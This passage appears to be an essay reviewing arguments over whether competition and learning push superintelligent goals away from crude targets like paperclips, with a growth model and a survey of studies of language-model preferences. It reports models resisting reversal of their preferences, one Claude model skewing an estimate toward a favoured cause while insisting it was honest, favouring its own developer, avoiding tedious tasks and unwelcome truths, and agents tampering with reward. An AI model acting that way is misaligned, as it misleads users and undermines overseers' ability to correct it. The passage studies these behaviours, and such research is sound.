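Ngo also has doubts. One is that highly compressed knowledge can be slow to use. A park ranger who learns the theory of evolution will understand her animals better, but she will still remember the details instead of working them out each time she needs them. Another is that an AI might resist changes to its goals, even if doing so made it less intelligent. Ngo finds this objection compelling enough to explore further, though he thinks it counts mainly against squiggles and not against other bad goals. Expertise can also make judgements more complicated. In a passage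 quoted in the same discussion of how people systematize preferences, the chess player Josh Waitzkin describes how simple rules about the value of each piece gradually gain exceptions, and then the exceptions gain rules of their own.

One commenter on Ngo's argument thought the simplicity of squiggles didn't matter, because giant mechanical clocks would be just as worthless. The commenter guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, but said this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

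Ngo and lumpenspace both start from the idea that learning changes how an agent represents its goal. But Ngo's argument implies that the goal will become thinner, meaning shorter to state, whereas lumpenspace expects motives to become more abstract and sensitive to context. So we can't tell from learning alone which way goals will move.

### Competition between goals

lumpenspace's *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition pushes goals away from simple targets such as paperclips. A paperclip maximiser has to use computing power to translate "bent wire" into each new physics, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that wants intelligence or power for its own sake has to do neither, because it can work directly with whatever the new physics contains, so lumpenspace expects it to win. lumpenspace thinks intelligence is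 useful in every niche, unlike claws, which help an animal in only one.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* and a commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* both point out that orthogonality is about which designs are possible, not which are likely. This common reply doesn't refute the selection argument, because Lumpenspace already accepts that such designs are possible.

A better reply is that an agent can pursue intelligence as a means until very late. In the toy universe, agents with different goals expanded in exactly the same way until their last move. Competition can't favour one agent over another while they do the same things with the same resources. Lumpenspace answers that this doesn't settle which agents will last, because their motives must also survive reflection, new ontologies and unforeseen dangers. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to a rival that wants intelligence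 for its own sake. That rival must keep deciding what counts as intelligence, which has no agreed definition even now. Either agent has an advantage only if its goal is easier to translate into new ontologies than the other's.

An agent that values intelligence for its own sake may also put too many resources into it. Suppose an agent grows fastest when it uses 10% of its resources for research. A paperclip maximiser that wants to grow will use 10%. One that values intelligence for its own sake may use 15% and grow more slowly. Similar reasoning supports the prediction that barely intelligent "locusts" might win. Others in the 2026 thread replied that intelligence often gains an agent more resources than it uses, as humans have shown, and that a successful group would combine clever agents with simple ones. This is a good defence of intelligence as a means, but it doesn't show that the winners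 must value it as an end.

Evolution gives another reason for doubt. Natural selection didn't make humans want only to spread their genes. Similarly, competition that favoured intelligence might produce agents that want various things other than intelligence and become intelligent in order to get them. Lumpenspace draws a different argument from human history, that old drives for exploration and status have developed into pursuits such as rocketry and category theory. People's goals clearly have broadened in this way, but our ancestors couldn't inspect their motives and protect them from change, whereas a superintelligence might.

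### How large the translation cost would have to be

A simple model shows how large the translation cost would have to be to matter. Suppose the rival doubles its resources n times. The paperclip maximiser spends a share ε of its investment on translation, so it manages only (1 − ε)n doublings in the same time. Its resources, as a fraction of its rival's, are then

2^(−εn).

Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts. Growing from one to the other takes about 44 doublings.

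| Share of investment spent on translation | Paperclip maximiser's resources compared with its rival's after 44 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 2.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 5% |

The paperclip maximiser would fall to half its rival's size only if it devoted about 2.3% more of its investment to translation than the rival did. Nobody has measured how much effort translation would take. But suppose physics goes through ten more revolutions, and each time the machine needs a million years of expert human thought to work out what a paperclip is. If it does as much thinking as a billion experts would in a century, translation takes up 10 million of its 100 billion years of thought, or 0.01%. On these invented but fairly generous numbers, translation would have to take more than 200 times as much thought to halve the machine's resources.

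Translating the goal would also take a mostly fixed amount of work. A participant in the discussion of systematized preferences suggests that minds translate their values to a more abstract level and store the result so they don't have to repeat the work. A machine that had decided what a paperclip was could use the answer in every factory it built. Translation would be a greater burden early on, because a machine with the thinking power of only a thousand experts would need a thousand years to do a million years of one expert's thinking. But it could postpone the question, because it will need energy and factories whatever paperclips turn out to be.

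A small disadvantage could still be decisive if it recurred over a long enough competition. An agent that falls behind by 0.01% in every round will have about 37% of its rival's resources after 10,000 rounds, and about 0.005% after 100,000. Lumpenspace's argument therefore holds only if translations use a lot of resources or if the competition is very long and ontologies keep changing throughout it. If physics were eventually complete, the paperclip maximiser could stop translating.

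A small advantage also matters less when there are few competitors. In the Moran process, a standard model of natural selection, one agent copies itself at each step while another disappears at random. If one of ten agents has a 0.01% advantage in copying itself, its descendants eventually take over about 10.0045% of the time, compared with 10% if it had no advantage. Among a million agents, the same advantage raises the chance from one in a million to about one in 10,000. So if only a handful of machines compete, luck will probably matter far more than a small disadvantage from translation.

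### A single dominant agent

Competition may also end early if a machine with a crude goal gains a large enough lead to stop any rival from appearing. Lumpenspace considers this the crux, and concedes that the essay's view would be much less comforting if one machine secured a thin goal before selection had time to work.

Lumpenspace answers that a sole ruler would have to keep thinking, because it would need to watch for new threats, repair itself, manage a solar system and control its own descendants. These jobs take intelligence, but a paperclip maximiser already has a reason to acquire as much as they need, since doing them keeps its supply of paperclips safe. With no rival to exploit small inefficiencies, it could also tolerate a translation cost much larger than 2.3%.

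Its descendants are a more serious problem. Taylor mentions as an open question how the distant parts of such an agent would coordinate, and whether they would change over time. The machine could store its goal with error-checking codes, which would make random copying mistakes extremely unlikely to go unnoticed. But two colonies thousands of light years apart could still discover the same new physics and reach different conclusions about what a paperclip is, even though their files matched perfectly. If each then tried to fill the galaxy with its own kind of clip, competition would begin again, this time between two paperclip maximisers.

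## What trained AI models show about the shape of their goals

Researchers can test existing AI systems for signs of either prediction, although nobody has built a paperclip maximiser. If training gives machines crude targets, some models should keep simple aims that their developers never intended. If lumpenspace is right, more capable models should have more abstract motives that depend more on context.

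Tests of behaviour can't reveal a terminal goal, since a paperclip maximiser pretending to be nice would give the same answers as a nice machine. Researchers can only ask narrower questions, such as whether a model's choices are consistent and whether its preferences affect its work.

### Whether preferences grow more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. After asking about each pair in both orders, they fitted a utility function to the answers, in which the chance of choosing x over y is

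P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x is one unit better than y on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1%. When the questions were open-ended, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also chose against having their strongest preferences reversed, as Bostrom's argument about protecting goals would predict, though they were only answering questions, not resisting an actual change.

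Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Presumably nobody intended this, but it is one odd preference in a long ranking, not a crude goal that overrides all the others. We also can't tell whether a model's goal is simple from how well a utility function fits its choices, since any consistent set of choices fits one.

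Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a harder test, based on the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote six variations of each, three worse and three better. They had each model compare all seven versions with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%.

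| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |

Reasoning before answering helped five of these six models, but larger models didn't reliably do better. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and with reasoning on, it scored about the same as Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. When comparing the seven versions with each other, the models could nearly always rank them correctly from best to worst.

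The test is harsh because each comparison has six steps from worst to best. A model that got each step right 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 61% of comparisons. But the test is also lenient, because a model passes if its choices never respond to the improvements. Opus 4.6 has the highest score in the table, yet its choices changed little as the versions improved. With reasoning on, only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically reliable trend. These results are good evidence against near-perfect coherence, but they don't show that the models' preferences are mostly noise.

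Both studies asked only for opinions, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (a correlation of −0.67). However, some weaker models tended to choose by position, favouring either the first option or the second regardless of the task. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because circular preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable, but a model that stops choosing by position hasn't necessarily acquired more coherent values.

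A simple rule can also make choices look coherent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that, in its test, Claude models always chose rationally between short-term and long-term options at horizons of one to five years. They apparently took the short-term option whenever the horizon was under ten years. At longer horizons, where this rule no longer helped, some of the smaller Claude models chose based on the order of the options.

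Earlier work on cultural values also gives reason for caution. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that rewording survey questions made models' answers less consistent than human survey data from the same countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) cites research in which small changes in phrasing shifted answers by more than the preferences themselves differed. Newer models may be more consistent, but not necessarily because they are more intelligent. Developers increasingly train coherence into models directly, according to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026).

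### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A preference isn't much of a goal if it appears only when somebody asks about it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and used them to correctly predict 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

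The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Judges who didn't know which outcome had been promised preferred the work done for the favoured one 51.2% of the time, which is close enough to half to be chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the judges preferred the result about 77% of the time, so the models could do better work.

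One possible explanation is that most of the outcomes involved saving lives, so even a low-ranked one gave the models no reason to try less hard. But Zhou and Ackerman found that promising a favoured outcome produced no better work than promising none. Work that would benefit a harmful cause did do worse, winning only about 40% of comparisons with work that had no cause attached.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found other cases where values changed a model's answers. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a donation would go to a good or bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted in favour of the good cause. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising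 until it reached 36 million, while repeating that it was being honest.

In other tests, Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering an investment in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than in OpenAI. GPT models didn't favour their own developer, OpenAI, on that question. An exploratory experiment also found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small, and don't claim that the models pursue these values robustly in other settings.

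The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found that models respond to a broad difference between good and bad causes. The fine rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured, such as whose lives to save first, had no detectable effect on the models' work. Models were probably not trained on charity bets about giraffes, so a concern for good causes that appears in those bets is fairly abstract. This partly supports lumpenspace's prediction, although neither study shows that such concerns grow stronger with intelligence.

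Other preferences are harder to connect with anything developers wanted. Wang and colleagues offered models a short or a long version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. At the same length of output, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. More capable models showed a stronger aversion to tedium, most clearly among the nine models that always reason before answering.

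The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear, choosing an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time. When asked to write about anything they liked, the models produced 400 essays, and another model labelled 336 of them contemplative. The models differed more when given tools and free time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

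A model that only wanted to satisfy its users would be unlikely to avoid the tedious work they want done, so these results count against the idea that models have only the literal goal their developers set. The extra motives may still be simple, since "avoid boring tasks" is about as short as "make paperclips". Wang and colleagues also couldn't test where the preferences came from, because they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training.

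In *Values in the Wild*, a study from Anthropic, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) looked for values in real conversations with language models and organised them into a hierarchy. However, the variety of values a model expresses is a poor measure of how complicated its goal is. A machine whose only goal was to please whoever it was talking to would look sensitive to context simply because its users differed, expressing patience to a worried parent, precision to an engineer and playfulness to a child.

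Preferences that researchers infer from a model's answers to questions can also fail to predict its choices in another setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such predictions with what models did in the last round of economic games, when they had no later rounds to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the models gained for themselves.

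### Mistaken goals and drifting goals

The classic demonstration of a crude target is a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over obstacles. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Fourie (2025) explains in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* that it differs from an ordinary failure because the system stays competent while pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

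The CoinRun experiment shows that training can leave an agent with a crude goal that looks right until circumstances change. But the agent was a small network with no language and little experience outside its game. It had no way to find out that people cared about the coin, whereas a modern language model has read a great deal about what people want.

More recent studies give a language model a goal in words and test whether the model keeps to it. Arike and colleagues (2025), in a *Technical Report* on goal drift, had agents trade stocks, some of which served the assigned goal while others served a competing one. An agent could drift by buying the wrong stocks or by failing to sell stocks it had bought for a temporary purpose once that purpose was over.

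*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents stuck well to the goal of making money for a fictional hedge fund, even under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often drifted from it too. The effect depended heavily on the setting, and was different when the agents sorted patients in a simulated emergency room.

We shouldn't treat the hedge fund's profit as the agent's own final goal. An agent that stops pursuing profit may still have the same deeper tendency to follow instructions, or to continue whatever pattern is in its context. These experiments measure how firmly models hold to an assigned task, which matters in practice, but a paperclip maximiser could do well or badly on them.

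Models may also fail without pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same across attempts at a problem, as it would if the model were pursuing a wrong goal, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety questionnaires, usually with at least 30 attempts at each problem. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their failures were about as inconsistent, or more so.

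This makes a machine that relentlessly pursues the wrong goal look less likely, but the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.20 is variance, and a larger model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance. Variance's share rises from 50% to 80%, yet the larger model's behaviour varies much less. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

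None of this shows whether a capable model would aim at the task or at its score on the task. Fourie describes the extreme case, in which an agent tampers with the system that calculates its reward. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose scores they thought matched the intended goal, so they couldn't measure which of the two a model was aiming at. They worry, but haven't shown, that as models improve, most of the remaining error will come from badly chosen training objectives. That would count against lumpenspace's prediction, because the most capable models would then follow a flawed target most literally.

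### Whether different models share concepts

Lumpenspace proposed testing whether increasingly capable models would keep their literal training targets through major changes in their ontology, but nobody has run the test. No current model has gone through an ontological crisis of the kind de Blanc describes. The nearest evidence comes from comparing the concepts of separately trained models. If those concepts are alike, translating a goal from one model to another should be easier.

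In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A model represents each input, such as a photograph or sentence, as a long list of numbers. Researchers compare how two models arrange the same inputs, either by looking at the whole arrangement or by checking only whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both.

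Larger models can look more alike by chance. If you compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and keep the best match, networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by measuring how much similarity remains when you shuffle the inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction largely removed the tendency for larger models to be more similar in their overall arrangement of inputs, but larger models still matched more closely in which inputs were nearest neighbours.

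Researchers still dispute whether models are converging. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in whole arrangements, so models may be converging after all. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what models are converging to.

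*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured how similarly networks arrange their representations. On a scale where 1 means identical arrangements, networks with random settings scored 0.864 and trained ones scored 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from building the networks in the same way. The trained models' representations of their inputs were more alike than their representations of the reasoning that followed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a similar arrangement doesn't prove that two models' representations are about the same things.

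Agreement about neighbouring concepts would still help with familiar cases. If an old and a new model both place diamond close to ruby and quartz, you could use those neighbours to find the new model's concept of diamond. But the two models could agree on all this and still disagree about whether lonsdaleite or simulated crystals count as diamond. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents requires the two agents to make the same predictions, which is a stronger condition than sharing neighbours.

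Models' values may be converging too. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utility functions, and Wang and colleagues found that models broadly agreed about which kinds of question to answer. The models learned from overlapping data, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is the main cause. The convergence would also fit the view that intelligence leads all minds to the same values. Testing between these explanations would require highly capable models that had learned from very different experience.

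Most comparisons of concepts also concern models of text and images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored whether models that predict the results of actions converge as well. An agent would need such a model to work out which actions lead to more diamond.
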